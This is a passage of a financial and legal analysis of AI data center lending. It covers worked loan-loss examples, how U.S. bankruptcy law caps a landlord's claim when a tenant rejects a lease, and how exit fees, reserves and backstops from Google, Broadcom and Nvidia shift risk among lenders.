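The accounting matters most to Meta's direct lenders, who may not realize how much it could owe elsewhere. Hyperion's bondholders know about their own guarantee, but they also need to know how many similar promises Meta has made, because they would be seeking payment from Meta alongside the El Paso investors and its other creditors. Schmedders notes that when S&P lowered its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for the debt on both campuses.

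## How a customer's exit or bankruptcy becomes a lender's loss

When a customer leaves a data center, the lenders' loss depends mostly on how soon another tenant arrives and how much it pays. The lenders lose very little if one moves in quickly at the old rent, but if the site earns much less, even those with the first claim on it can lose money. A customer can also leave through bankruptcy, which no contract term can exclude, and American law then limits what the landlord can claim.

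### An $8 billion loan

In this hypothetical example, a project company borrows $8 billion at 7 percent to build an 800-megawatt campus, which it leases to one tenant for 15 years. At $13 million per megawatt, the campus costs $10.4 billion, so the owners put in $2.4 billion. The price per megawatt is toward the top of the $8 million to $14 million range that Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* gives for a building without chips. The tenant brings its own chips and pays the running costs, so all the rent is available for debt payments.

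The company repays the loan in 15 equal annual payments:

annual payment = $8 billion × 0.07 ÷ (1 − 1.07^−15) ≈ $878 million

The rent is $1,142 million a year, which gives a coverage ratio of 1.3. The rent could fall by 23 percent and still cover the payments.

Suppose the tenant stays but its rent starts a year late, and the lenders want only interest until then. The interest comes to $560 million. A reserve holding six months' interest covers half of that, leaving $280 million unpaid. The owners could pay it by putting in about 12 percent more than they have already invested. Or the lenders could add it to the loan, which would raise the annual payment to $909 million and lower the coverage ratio to 1.26. The lenders would probably be wise to do so, because the tenant still wants the building and its rent still covers the debt comfortably.

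If nobody finds the money, the company defaults even though a good tenant is waiting to move in. Quinn Emanuel notes that most data center loan agreements contain cross-default provisions, under which a default on one loan can put the borrower's other loans in default too.

The loss is much larger if the tenant leaves before paying any rent, perhaps because the site is late. Say the campus stands empty for a year, and a new tenant then signs a 15-year lease at 30 percent less. The rent is now $799 million, and the coverage ratio on the original payments is 0.91. Meanwhile, a year of unpaid interest has raised the debt to $8.56 billion. (This assumes that any reserve goes on taxes, insurance and upkeep.)

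A new lender that also wants a ratio of 1.3 would cap annual payments at $615 million. Over 15 years, those payments would repay a loan of about $5.6 billion. The project company therefore cannot refinance $2.96 billion of its debt, or about 35 percent.

| After the tenant leaves | Coverage ratio on the original payments | Debt the new rent supports | Debt owed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty for one year, same rent | 1.30 | $8.0 billion | $8.56 billion | 7% |
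| Empty for one year, 30 percent less rent | 0.91 | $5.6 billion | $8.56 billion | 35% |
| Empty for two years, 30 percent less rent | 0.91 | $5.6 billion | $9.16 billion | 39% |
| Empty for one year, 50 percent less rent | 0.65 | $4.0 billion | $8.56 billion | 53% |

The new rent affects the gap far more than the length of the vacancy does. A second empty year widens the gap by only four percentage points, so lenders who can afford to wait might reasonably hold out for a better tenant.

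### What a 2 percent risk would cost

If a tenant had a 2 percent chance of leaving each year, and its exit would cost lenders 35 percent of the loan, they would lose an average of 0.7 percent of the loan a year. They would need about 0.7 percentage points of extra yield to break even. Over 15 years, the chance that the tenant leaves would be about one in four.

This estimate may be too high, because it treats the whole refinancing gap as a loss. If the lenders kept the loan and collected all $799 million of rent every year, the payments would have a present value of about $7.3 billion at a 7 percent discount rate. Their loss would be about 15 percent, and the extra yield they needed would drop to 0.3 percentage points.

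Whether lenders can wait depends partly on the kind of debt they hold. A bank with a four-year loan needs someone to refinance it when it matures, while a long-term bondholder can keep collecting payments. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) reports that the analyst Advait Arun had worried about a large amount of data center debt coming due at around the same time, but was less concerned by the summer of 2026 because developers were selling more bonds. He still worried about concentration and about chips that lose value faster than their leases run out.

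The loss also shrinks as the company repays the loan. If the tenant left after five years, the debt would be $6.6 billion, including a year's unpaid interest, and the gap would be about 15 percent. After seven years there would be almost no gap. This assumes that a new tenant would sign for 15 years at only 30 percent less, which is optimistic for an older building. The estimate also leaves out exit fees and guarantees, which would reduce the loss.

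Other omissions make the estimate too low. It leaves out refitting costs, legal fees and late-delivery penalties, and it assumes that the landlord eventually finds a new tenant. It also ignores that tenants are most likely to leave when demand for AI computing is weak, which may be when the lenders' other investments are losing money too. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that shares in listed data center landlords used to move about half as much as the stock market and now move about as much. Investors usually want compensation beyond the average loss if the loss tends to come in a slump.

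The 2 percent is the least certain figure. AI leases have too short a history for anyone to estimate it well, and it should be different for a lease with a free exit after 180 days of delay than for one with no exit.

### Who loses first

The owners lose first, because they receive only what is left after the project company has paid its lenders. Some projects also have junior debt, which ranks behind the senior debt and usually earns more interest. Reserves pay bills while cash is short, so they may run out before anyone has formally lost anything, but they help little if a site's rent has permanently fallen.

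Suppose the $8 billion consists of $6 billion of senior debt and $2 billion of junior debt, both at 7 percent for simplicity. The tenant leaves, a year passes without any interest payments, and the lenders sell the campus.

| Sale price | Senior lenders, owed $6.42 billion | Junior lenders, owed $2.14 billion | Owners, who invested $2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $6.42 billion | $2.14 billion | $1.44 billion |
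| $7.3 billion | $6.42 billion | $0.88 billion | Nothing |
| $5.6 billion | $5.6 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

The $7.3 billion price is the value of 15 years of the lower rent, and $5.6 billion is what a buyer could pay using only money borrowed against that rent. At the lowest price, the senior lenders lose 13 percent and the junior lenders lose everything. A lender's place in the repayment order can therefore matter as much as the exit clause.

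The lender's loss also depends on the owners' share of the cost, which is 23 percent in this example. At Hyperion it is only about 10 percent, by Van Nieuwerburgh's calculation, so a fairly small fall in value would wipe out the owners' money. Meta's residual value guarantee is meant to protect bondholders if the value falls further.

Once the owners expect to receive nothing, they have little reason to spend more on the site, and the lenders may need to take control of it. Quinn Emanuel describes the usual steps in a case about an office property with a $149 million mortgage. After a default, the lenders' trustee sued, had a court appoint a receiver to manage the building, and moved toward foreclosure. A receiver at an AI data center would also have to keep the cooling equipment running and the power contracts in force, or there would be much less for the next tenant to rent.

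### What makes an empty site hard to re-let

The investment firm KKR has been avoiding data centers in remote areas because it worries that they would be hard to reuse when their leases end, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the October article on JRJ. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that a company can train a large model far from its users, but often needs computers near a population center to answer their questions quickly. A remote site may therefore appeal only to companies that train models, while a site near a large city could serve either purpose.

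But developers often choose remote sites because they can get enough electricity there. New power connections can take years, so a remote campus with a working supply may be easier to re-let than a well-placed one still waiting for a grid connection. If the first tenant left because the power was late, the next tenant will face the same problem.

The age of the first tenant's chips also matters, even if the tenant removes them, because a building designed for one generation of chips may need new cooling and wiring for the next. Ordinary server racks once drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, while modern AI racks draw 80 to 120 or more, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. A replacement tenant will either ask the landlord to pay for the new cooling and wiring or offer less rent.

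The chips' age matters even more if the lenders' collateral includes them. Quinn Emanuel reports that CoreWeave spreads the cost of its chips over six years, while project lawyers and engineers generally expect them to last three or four and some analysts only two or three. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, equipment for an 800-megawatt campus costs about $22.4 billion. After three years, a lender would value it at $11.2 billion if it assumed a six-year life, but at nothing if it assumed a three-year life.

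Data center space has recently been fairly easy to re-let. The newsletter Data Center Richness puts the vacancy rate for large blocks of space at about 1 percent and says that when tenants backed out of several big deals, others quickly took the capacity. This is evidence against the gloomier forecasts, but in each case a single tenant pulled out while most other companies wanted more space.

A low vacancy rate can also rise quickly. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, the United States has about 50 gigawatts of data center capacity and another 36 gigawatts under construction. Even if the 1 percent vacancy rate applied to all 50 gigawatts, only half a gigawatt would be empty. Losing the tenant at the invented campus alone would more than double that. If several large tenants cut back together, lenders would be trying to fill many such campuses at once, and the companies most able to lease them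 would include those that had just left.

### When the AI lab can leave but its supplier can't

Suppose the tenant of the invented campus is a neocloud that sells all its computing capacity to one AI lab. The lab can leave after five years, but the neocloud has to pay rent for 15.

Jeffrey Moerdler, a data center lawyer, calls neoclouds "WeWork 2.0" in Haynes Boone's *Moerdler in Bisnow*. WeWork signed long office leases and rented desks to customers for much shorter periods, until it went bankrupt. The comparison fits the lease terms well, but a neocloud can lose its income more suddenly because one customer may supply most of it. Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to Schmedders.

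In another respect, a neocloud's landlord is better off than WeWork's landlords were, because rent is a small part of what AI computing costs. At $20 million per megawatt a year, toward the low end of CoreWeave's prices on long contracts, the campus would bring in $16 billion a year, and the rent is about 7 percent of that. If the lab left, the neocloud could pay the landlord by reselling a small part of the capacity.

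However, it also has to pay for the chips. If it borrowed the whole $22.4 billion at 10 percent for five years, it would owe the chip lenders about $5.9 billion a year. Rent would bring its fixed payments to $7.05 billion a year, before electricity and staff. Its prices could fall by a little over half before it ran short. If they fell by 70 percent, it would earn $4.8 billion, enough to cover the rent but not the chip debt as well.

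The chip lenders would then have a good reason to let the neocloud keep paying rent, because the chips earn nothing without a building and power. That protects the building's lenders while the chips are still worth running. Once the chips are obsolete, the neocloud needs new ones and a new customer to keep paying rent, and it may not find either.

Another company sometimes agrees to buy a supplier's unsold capacity. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to do this for CoreWeave through early 2032, in a deal worth $6.3 billion, according to Chicago Booth. That averages a little under $1 billion a year, less than the rent on the hypothetical campus.

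Many lenders can depend on one AI lab, as Anthropic's computing supply shows. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* describes five data centers that Anthropic obtained through Fluidstack. Five companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, and Google gave conditional support in case Fluidstack stopped paying. If Anthropic left, Fluidstack would still owe rent at all five sites. If Fluidstack then failed to pay, lenders to all five companies might need Google's support at about the same time.

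### What bankruptcy does to a lease

A neocloud that has lost its main customer may file for bankruptcy. Section 365 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, *Executory contracts and unexpired leases*, allows a bankruptcy trustee, with court approval, to "assume or reject" an unexpired lease, which means to keep it or stop performing it. In a reorganization, the company usually stays in charge and makes this choice itself.

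The landlord cannot use the contract to remove the tenant's power to reject the lease in bankruptcy. A hell-or-high-water clause may require the tenant to pay rent even if the building has no power, cooling or roof, but after rejection the landlord has only a claim for money against a company that cannot pay all its creditors.

A bankrupt tenant generally has to keep paying rent while it decides whether to keep the lease, which can take up to 210 days, or longer if the landlord agrees. To keep it, the tenant must make up any missed payments. This gives the project company some income for a few months and its lenders time to look for a replacement tenant.

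A bankrupt tenant can decide separately whether to keep or reject each lease. The drugstore chain Rite Aid and WeWork both used bankruptcy to shed a large share of their leases, according to Proskauer's *Navigating a Tenant's Bankruptcy* (2024). A bankrupt neocloud with ten data centers would presumably keep those with cheap power and low rents. Lenders would get back the expensive and awkward ones, so a forecast based on the average site would underestimate their losses. The tenant could also threaten to reject a lease to get the landlord to lower the rent.

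Rejecting a lease breaches it but does not automatically end it, as the law firm Patterson Belknap notes, citing a 2019 Supreme Court decision. The landlord can claim damages, but unless it holds collateral, its claim ranks behind the tenant's secured lenders, the costs of the bankruptcy and certain priority debts. Proskauer says such claims often receive nothing. Specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion directly against chips and other assets, by Chicago Booth's count, so much of what a bankrupt neocloud owns may already be pledged to other lenders.

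### The cap on the landlord's claim

Even the claim itself is limited. Section 502(b)(6) of the Bankruptcy Code, which Jones Day's *Statutory Cap on Lease Rejection Damage Claims in Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes in full, allows a landlord to claim future rent for 15 percent of the remaining term, but for at least one year and at most three. The landlord can also claim rent that was already due:

maximum claim = rent for the greater of one year or 15 percent of the remaining term (up to three years) + rent already unpaid

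Suppose the tenant of the $8 billion project goes bankrupt and rejects the lease, with no rent already overdue.

| When the tenant goes bankrupt | Rent remaining under the lease | Debt outstanding | Maximum claim for future rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the lease | $17.1 billion | $8.0 billion | $2.57 billion |
| After five years | $11.4 billion | $6.2 billion | $1.71 billion |
| After ten years | $5.7 billion | $3.6 billion | $1.14 billion |

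The maximum claim is about 30 percent of the debt in each case, and the landlord may collect only a fraction of it. If the tenant goes bankrupt after five years and the landlord re-lets the site a year later at 30 percent lower rent, the landlord's loss has a present value of about $3.2 billion. The cap reduces its claim to $1.71 billion. If the tenant's estate pays 20 cents on the dollar, the landlord receives about $343 million, roughly a third of the $1 billion gap that would remain after refinancing.

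The recovery of twenty cents on the dollar is an assumption. *Distressed AI data centers and bankruptcy*, an anonymous post on Compute Law Blog, says that bondholders in some failed telecom companies recovered about that much in the early 2000s. A neocloud whose chips still had buyers could repay more.

The cap keeps a landlord's claim for many years of future rent from crowding out the tenant's other creditors. Before 1934, landlords could not claim future rent in a bankruptcy. Congress then allowed a limited claim. A federal appeals court defended the limit in 1936 because "the appraisal of realty at a distant time is the merest guess," which is at least as true of an AI data center's rent in 2040.

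### How courts calculate the cap

Courts disagree about whether the 15 percent applies to the remaining time or the remaining rent. Under the "time approach", the landlord claims the rent due in the first 15 percent of the remaining term. Under the "rent approach", it claims 15 percent of all the remaining rent. Both approaches give the same amount when rent is constant, as in the table. If the rent in the example rose by 3 percent a year over the ten remaining years, the time approach would give $1.73 billion and the rent approach $1.96 billion.

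Earlier decisions in New York's main bankruptcy court favored the rent approach, and one called it "logically sounder". Wiles (2023), in *In re Cortlandt Liquidating LLC*, instead read the 15 percent as a measure of time, because it sits in the statute between "one year" and "three years". Every reported decision Wiles could find since the start of 2012 had reached the same conclusion. A district court upheld the ruling in March 2024, according to Jones Day's *New York District Court* (2024).

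The time approach now looks like the safer assumption, although Proskauer noted in January 2024 that no federal appeals court had settled the question. The difference matters fairly little to lenders because, if claims recover 20 cents on the dollar, the extra $230 million in the claim would bring the project company only about $47 million.

Some claims fall outside the cap. Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2026) describes a test under which the cap doesn't apply to a claim the landlord would have even if the tenant had kept the lease. Wiles applied similar reasoning to a store and found that the cap applied to the cost of clearing it out, but not to the repairs the tenant already owed or the claims of its unpaid contractors. At a data center, a landlord might recover more by showing that the tenant had failed to maintain the cooling system, since the tenant owed that work whether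 it stayed or left.

The cap can also apply when the tenant can pay everyone. In November 2025 a Missouri judge capped a landlord's $9.7 million claim against the former 23andMe, a genetic testing company, even though the company's shareholders might still receive money. Jones Day points out that Chapter 11, the part of bankruptcy law used for most large reorganizations, does not require a company to be insolvent. Courts still disagree about whether a financially healthy company may use it.

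A large technology company is very unlikely to file for bankruptcy to escape one lease, because the filing would disrupt all its other borrowing. But if it signed the lease through a subsidiary with few assets, it could let the subsidiary fail. The landlord's recovery would then depend on whether the parent had guaranteed the rent.

### Guarantees and compute contracts

A guarantor that is not bankrupt generally owes the full amount it promised. In the example, a solvent parent that had guaranteed the lease would owe the whole $3.2 billion loss, even though the claim against the bankrupt tenant's estate would be capped at $1.71 billion.

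If the guarantor itself is bankrupt, most courts apply the cap to the claim against it. In the case Wiles decided, the department store company Century 21 had guaranteed an affiliate's lease near Lincoln Center in New York. Century 21 went bankrupt, but the affiliate did not. The affiliate moved out and handed over the keys. The landlord refused to accept that the lease had ended and claimed about $44 million from Century 21. The courts capped the claim anyway, calling the lease "functionally dead". They then deducted about $7.6 million that the landlord had already drawn from a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay.

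A guarantee is worth most when the guarantor is likely to survive the tenant's failure. On that basis, Google's promise to support Fluidstack's rent should be worth more than a neocloud's promise to support its own subsidiary. A few courts, including one in Texas in 2011, have refused to cap claims against bankrupt guarantors, but a lender would be taking a chance by relying on those rulings.

The cap may also apply to payments that the lease describes in other ways. An exit fee equal to the outstanding debt, as Clifford Chance recommends, would be $6.2 billion after five years. A bankrupt tenant could argue that this fee is compensation for ending the lease, and that the landlord can so claim only $1.71 billion. It could make the same argument about a residual value guarantee. The landlord might reply that the "lease" was really a loan, which the cap would not cover, but it could then lose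 its rights as an owner.

A bankrupt customer can also reject a compute contract, because section 365 covers both leases and contracts that both sides are still performing. But the cap on a landlord's claim applies only to a "lease of real property", so it doesn't limit the compute supplier's claim. If an AI lab rejected a contract with $10 billion left to pay, the supplier could claim its full loss, after allowing for what it earned by reselling the capacity. The same should be true of a lease of chips.

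The supplier may still collect little, because a failed AI lab might have few assets that other companies want to buy. If the lab's failure bankrupted a neocloud supplier, the neocloud's landlord could fare worse. The landlord's claim against the neocloud would be capped, unlike the neocloud's claim against the lab, and the landlord would share whatever the neocloud recovered with the neocloud's other creditors.

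Many data center agreements combine space with services. Compute Law Blog describes colocation contracts, under which a customer keeps its own servers in someone else's building, as part property lease and part technology service. A bankrupt customer would want the court to treat the whole agreement as a lease so that the cap applied, while the landlord would want as much of the price as possible to count as payment for power, cooling and security. No major company devoted to AI data centers had filed for Chapter 11 by May 2026, according to the same blog, so lenders have little guidance on which payments a court would treat as rent. A cautious lender would assume that the cap covers the full payment.

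## Terms that protect lenders, and their limits

Lenders can bargain for terms that keep a customer in the contract or provide money if it leaves. Each term covers only some kinds of exit, and somebody has to pay for it. The most valuable is usually a backstop from a company as financially strong as Google, but Google's backstops generally take effect only after the site is finished.

### Termination payments

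An exit fee equal to the outstanding debt protects lenders if the tenant chooses to leave and pays the fee. Leases often set a schedule of fees at signing, but the debt may later differ from the scheduled amount. On the 200-megawatt campus, a fee based on the original loan would be $1.65 billion after five years. If the lenders had added $70 million of unpaid interest to the loan at the start, the company would owe about $1.75 billion by then, and the fee would fall $98 million short. Tying the fee to the actual debt avoids this problem, but the tenant will want a cap so that the developer can't borrow more at the tenant's expense.

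The fee also has to reach the lenders. Core Scientific, the data center builder, has a 364-day loan under which any termination fee from a tenant must go toward repayment, according to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Without such a term, the borrower might spend the money on other bills or pay it out to its owners.

Exit fees protect lenders best when a financially healthy tenant chooses to leave. Tenants usually owe no fee if they exit because of late delivery or bad service, and bankruptcy law may cap what a landlord can claim from a failed tenant.

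### Direct agreements

A lease is a contract between the tenant and the project company, so lenders have no automatic right to be told when the project company breaches it. The tenant could send the project company a default notice, wait 30 days and leave before the lenders knew anything was wrong. In a direct agreement with the lenders, the tenant promises to send them a copy of any default notice and to give them extra time to fix the problem. If the lenders have to take control of the project first, the tenant usually has to wait for that too, and then accept the new landlord they choose.

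Suppose the developer of the 200-megawatt campus runs out of money with $100 million of work left, just as the tenant gains the right to leave. Lenders with $2 billion in the site would probably spend the $100 million if they had another 90 days to finish the work. But a tenant with its chips in storage would lose far more during those 90 days than the lenders would lose in interest. The tenant therefore bears most of the cost of giving lenders this protection, and has good reason to resist a long extension.

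The extra time a direct agreement gives lenders helps only if they can fix what went wrong. They can pay a contractor or replace a poor operator, but they can't speed up a grid connection. A direct agreement also doesn't protect them when a tenant pays its exit fee or declines to renew, because the developer hasn't defaulted. The same problem can arise if the lease lets the tenant leave after a long-stop date but doesn't treat the delay as a default. A careful lender would have the direct agreement expressly mention that right.

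### Completion guarantees and reserves

A completion guarantee deals with late delivery more directly. The developer's parent, or another well-funded investor, promises to finish the site and pay any extra cost. Stronger versions require the guarantor to repay the loan if it can't finish the site.

Many developers are too small for their completion guarantees to be worth much. TeraWulf is building a campus for Anthropic in Hawesville, Kentucky, and estimated the development cost at $4 billion to $4.5 billion, according to Moadel's *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* (2026). The company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $45 million, and the stock market valued it at about $5.8 billion in early November, according to 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026). If TeraWulf guaranteed completion and the work went badly, it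 would probably have to sell shares at a falling price.

TeraWulf has hired the engineering company Fluor to build all three buildings on the campus. Construction contracts commonly make the builder pay for delays, but they tend to cap those payments well below the value of a lost 20-year lease.

An interest reserve is money set aside, usually from the loan itself, to pay interest when rent is late. Six months' interest on the 200-megawatt campus comes to $70 million, and borrowing that sum costs the developer $4.9 million a year, less whatever the reserve earns. The reserve can cover a short delay. If the tenant has left for good, it runs out after six months without repaying any of the $2 billion loan.

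Reserves get expensive on larger projects. TeraWulf plans to fund the Kentucky campus with about $5 billion of bonds and $1 billion of its own money (Faisal, 2026, *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale*). At 7 percent, the bonds would cost $350 million a year in interest. Covering 18 months of construction would take about $525 million, less any rent from the first halls to open, and each further six months would add $175 million.

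### Early repayment of principal

Early repayment reduces what lenders can lose if a customer leaves, though it doesn't stop the customer from leaving. Many loans include a cash sweep, which uses some of the money left after scheduled payments to repay principal early. The owners therefore wait longer for their profits.

On the 200-megawatt campus, the project company has $60 million left over each year. If a cash sweep put half of that toward repaying the loan early, the debt after five years would be about $1.48 billion instead of $1.65 billion. The lenders would still be badly exposed if the tenant left then, and a sweep repays nothing before rent begins.

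A joint venture between TeraWulf and Fluidstack planned to sell $1.275 billion of notes with a similar term. Scheduled repayments start when the lease does, and the venture must offer to use half of its excess cash to repay more, according to Yahoo Finance's *TeraWulf and Fluidstack joint venture plans $1.275B secured note offering*. The debt was projected to fall to $700 million over five years. That is faster than most building loans are repaid, but it leaves 55 percent of the debt for a new lender to refinance, and the building was initially worth only $1.36 billion.

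Chip loans are usually repaid quickly because chips lose value quickly. In December 2026, SpaceX agreed to lease up to $51.3 billion of AI chips from a company that Apollo manages. SpaceX pays 15 percent of the cost of each batch before the lessor buys it and the rest in 19 equal quarterly installments. According to Cape Fear Advisors' account of the terms, the lessor would have recovered about half of the cost after two years. These early payments protect the lessor, but they require a customer with plenty of cash.

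### Parent guarantees and two CoreWeave loans

A parent guarantee lets lenders pursue the parent when the project company can't pay, however the customer exited the contract. It also reduces how much the parent can borrow for other purposes. The rates on two of CoreWeave's 2026 loans suggest how much lenders value such a guarantee. Both are delayed-draw term loans, which the borrower takes in stages. Cape Fear Advisors took the rates from CoreWeave's quarterly report.

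| | DDTL 4.0 | DDTL 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Date and size | March 2026, $8.5 billion | August 2026, $2.6 billion |
| What lenders mainly rely on | Meta's contract and the equipment serving it | The equipment and CoreWeave's guarantee |
| Claim on CoreWeave itself | Only in limited cases | Yes |
| Effective interest rate | 7 percent | 11 percent |

Lenders accepted an interest rate four percentage points lower on the loan that gave them almost no claim on CoreWeave, a difference of $104 million a year on $2.6 billion. They evidently preferred Meta's promise to pay over CoreWeave's guarantee. But the loans also differ in date and size, and CoreWeave guarantees another loan, DDTL 5.0, at 9 percent, so Meta's promise probably explains less than the full four points.

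Repayment of the cheaper loan still depends on CoreWeave running the chips well, because Meta might otherwise pay less or leave. The lenders could then recover little from CoreWeave, since the loan is non-recourse and the exceptions typically cover things like fraud. Lenders on the more expensive loan could claim from CoreWeave, but it might be unable to pay them if it had just lost a large customer. They have some extra protection because they financed only 70 percent of the chips' cost and CoreWeave must repay them monthly between February 2027 and July 2031.

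### Insurance

A developer can insure against physical damage from events such as fires and storms, and against the income it loses while it rebuilds. These policies generally don't pay when an undamaged building opens late because it lacks a permit or grid connection. An AI data center is more likely to miss its long-stop date for one of those reasons than because of physical damage.

Lenders can also pay an insurer to bear part of the loss if a borrower defaults. This credit insurance can cover losses from almost any tenant's exit, because the project company will usually default once its only tenant has gone. But the October article on JRJ cites a survey from months earlier by the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson, in which some insurers of such loans said their data center exposure was at or near its limit. At one large European bank, selling loans or passing on their risk can take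 five months, and the bank has less capacity for new loans in the meantime.

A credit default swap pays the buyer if a named company, such as Oracle, defaults on its own debt. A lender can use one to hedge against an Oracle bankruptcy, but it pays nothing if a tenant uses a contractual right to leave and keeps paying its other debts. The price of protection against Oracle's default also reached a record high in October 2026.

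### How Google's backstop works

Google's backstops are promises to cover the rent if a smaller or unrated tenant stops paying, so that the developer can borrow against the lease on better terms. Google has provided them most often for Fluidstack and Anthropic.

Lenders don't need a guarantee of the whole rent if the guaranteed part is enough to repay them. In the first deals, Google guaranteed roughly half of the rent. At TeraWulf's site in Barker, New York, it guaranteed $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's first $3.7 billion in leases. After Fluidstack leased more space there, Google's guarantee rose to $3.2 billion, the same amount that TeraWulf borrowed through its bonds. Bloomberg's *Google Backs Crypto Miner Deal In Rush for AI Data Centers* (2025) reports that Google also guaranteed $1.4 billion of a $3 billion Fluidstack contract with the developer Cipher.

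Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025) reported that investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for the $3.2 billion of TeraWulf bonds. Moody's and Fitch still rated the bonds as junk, at Ba2 and BB. Those ratings were reasonable, because the tenant owes no rent for Google to guarantee until the building opens.

Banks found the same limit at a campus in Hubbard, Texas, that the developer Nexus is building for Anthropic. *Anthropic数据中心拟获150亿美元银团贷款 谷歌提供有限担保* (观点新媒体, 2026) reports that Nexus was negotiating a $15 billion loan for the campus and its power plant, and that Google was to supply chips and a limited guarantee. Even with the guarantee, the debt had junk status. *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the banks, led by Morgan Stanley, planned to pass the debt to bond investors as soon as Nexus had drawn the money.

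By the end of September 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had signed backstops for $48.0 billion of other companies' leases, up from $16.9 billion nine months earlier, and had promised another $27.7 billion. These figures come from Alphabet's quarterly report, as described in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026).

In return for its guarantees, Google received rights in the early deals to buy about 14 percent of TeraWulf and 5.4 percent of Cipher. It also wins customers for its AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). In *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, Dina (2026) sees winning these customers as the purpose of the guarantees. Anthropic has agreed to take several gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027 and needs buildings to put the chips in.

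### The Kentucky leases

Anthropic's 20-year leases at Hawesville cover about 401 megawatts and should bring TeraWulf about $19 billion, or $950 million a year on average. On November 4, 2026, TeraWulf disclosed three agreements with Google, one for each building.

If Anthropic misses a payment or goes bankrupt, Google must be notified as agreed. Google can then pay the rent due and take over as tenant. Under certain conditions, it can instead pay a termination fee, which gives it the right to take ownership of Raylan Data, the TeraWulf subsidiary that signed the leases. 智东西's summary of the agreements gives no figure for the fee. To protect bondholders fully, the fee would have to cover whatever Raylan owed them at the time.

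Google's promise for each building starts only when the last data hall in that building begins to earn rent. TeraWulf expects to deliver the halls between late 2027 and the second quarter of 2028. Moadel points out that this leaves the construction risk with TeraWulf and its lenders. It also leaves rent uncovered while a building is only partly open. If a building's first hall opened in December and its last in March, and Anthropic failed to pay in January, Google would owe nothing.

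Google's promise to support the rent may also end early, because it lapses once Anthropic has kept a solid investment-grade rating for three months. Faisal, citing the Financial Times, reports that TeraWulf expects Anthropic to reach that point in 2028. If both forecasts are right, Google might support the rent for less than a year of a 20-year lease. Lenders would then rely on Anthropic alone, and would want to know whether Google's promise resumes if Anthropic later loses the rating.

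That may be less alarming than it sounds, because Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. This would cover the average annual rent at the Kentucky site for 85 years, though Anthropic has many other bills. Blackstone has warned investors that the rating may not come straight away. If it comes late, Google's support lasts longer, so the arrangement helps lenders most while Anthropic's credit is in doubt.

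Google also has an exit right. During the first six years of its support, however, it can't leave a lease if the building's TPUs can use at least 50 percent of the electricity set aside for Anthropic (Brinsa 2026, *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*). A lender therefore has to watch which chips Anthropic installs. If Anthropic replaced most of its TPUs with another company's chips, it could weaken the guarantee without missing a payment.

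The six years of protection probably cover the first bondholders. They run from mid-2028 to 2034, and TeraWulf will have to repay the Kentucky bonds around the end of 2031 if, like its 2025 bonds, they fall due after five years. Lenders who refinance the bonds then would have less than three years of protection left, on leases that run until about 2048.

Anthropic and TeraWulf pay Google a fee for the Kentucky guarantee, and Google receives no shares this time. Google already owns part of Anthropic, and it could use the buildings itself if Anthropic failed. Brinsa argues that a backer with these rights would control the capacity if AI revenue arrived late. Lenders should mostly welcome that, because a guarantor that wants the buildings has less reason to dispute whether it must pay.

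These terms don't help lenders if Anthropic leaves lawfully, because Google covers only what Anthropic owes, and a tenant that uses a no-fee exit for late delivery owes nothing.

### Chip makers' backstops

Under a backstop agreement, Broadcom covers any shortfall if the owner of the chips leased to Anthropic has to sell them. Filings Digest's *The Buildout Goes Off-Balance-Sheet* (2026) found that Broadcom's quarterly report lists a five-year arrangement with Apollo worth about $29 billion, which is apparently part of the same deal.

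If the owner still owed $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $8 billion if the chips sold for $12 billion, and $15 billion if they sold for only $5 billion. Google's cost in Kentucky depends mainly on the rent, and Google can use the building it pays for. Broadcom's cost rises as AI chips lose value, which is likely to happen when its sales are weak. Broadcom agreed to this because the deal sells a very large number of chips.

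*AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to a $250 billion backstop so that OpenAI could lease space in a vast data center from the Japanese investment company SoftBank. SoftBank was unwilling to rely on OpenAI alone.

Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* (2026) reports that, for other projects, Nvidia says it may support the resale value of up to 25 percent of a deal. If that means a quarter of the cost, Nvidia would cover at most $1.4 billion of the $5.6 billion of equipment on a 200-megawatt campus. Suppose lenders had financed 70 percent of that equipment, the customer left before repaying anything, and the chips sold for 30 percent of their cost. The lenders would be $2.24 billion short, and would still lose $840 million after Nvidia paid in full.

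### Moving the risk to a few large companies

These terms make a loss on one loan less likely, but most of them do so by making another company pay. In October 2026 Tucker Roberts, an analyst at the trading firm Citadel Securities, argued that the market could run out of investors before it ran out of guarantors. Lenders quoted alongside Roberts were already worried about how much of their money depended on the same few companies.

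Suppose an insurer's exposure limit lets it hold no more than $1 billion of debt that depends on Google, and it already owns $600 million of Alphabet's bonds. It can buy another $400 million of bonds that Google backs. After that, it has to refuse the next project that Google backs, however good the lease is, because Google's backing makes the debt count toward the limit.

The guarantees also depend on the same tenants. If Anthropic stopped paying, the developers in Kentucky and Texas could claim payment from Google, and the owner of Anthropic's chips could claim it from Broadcom. Google would at the same time lose a large TPU customer and much of the value of its Anthropic shares.

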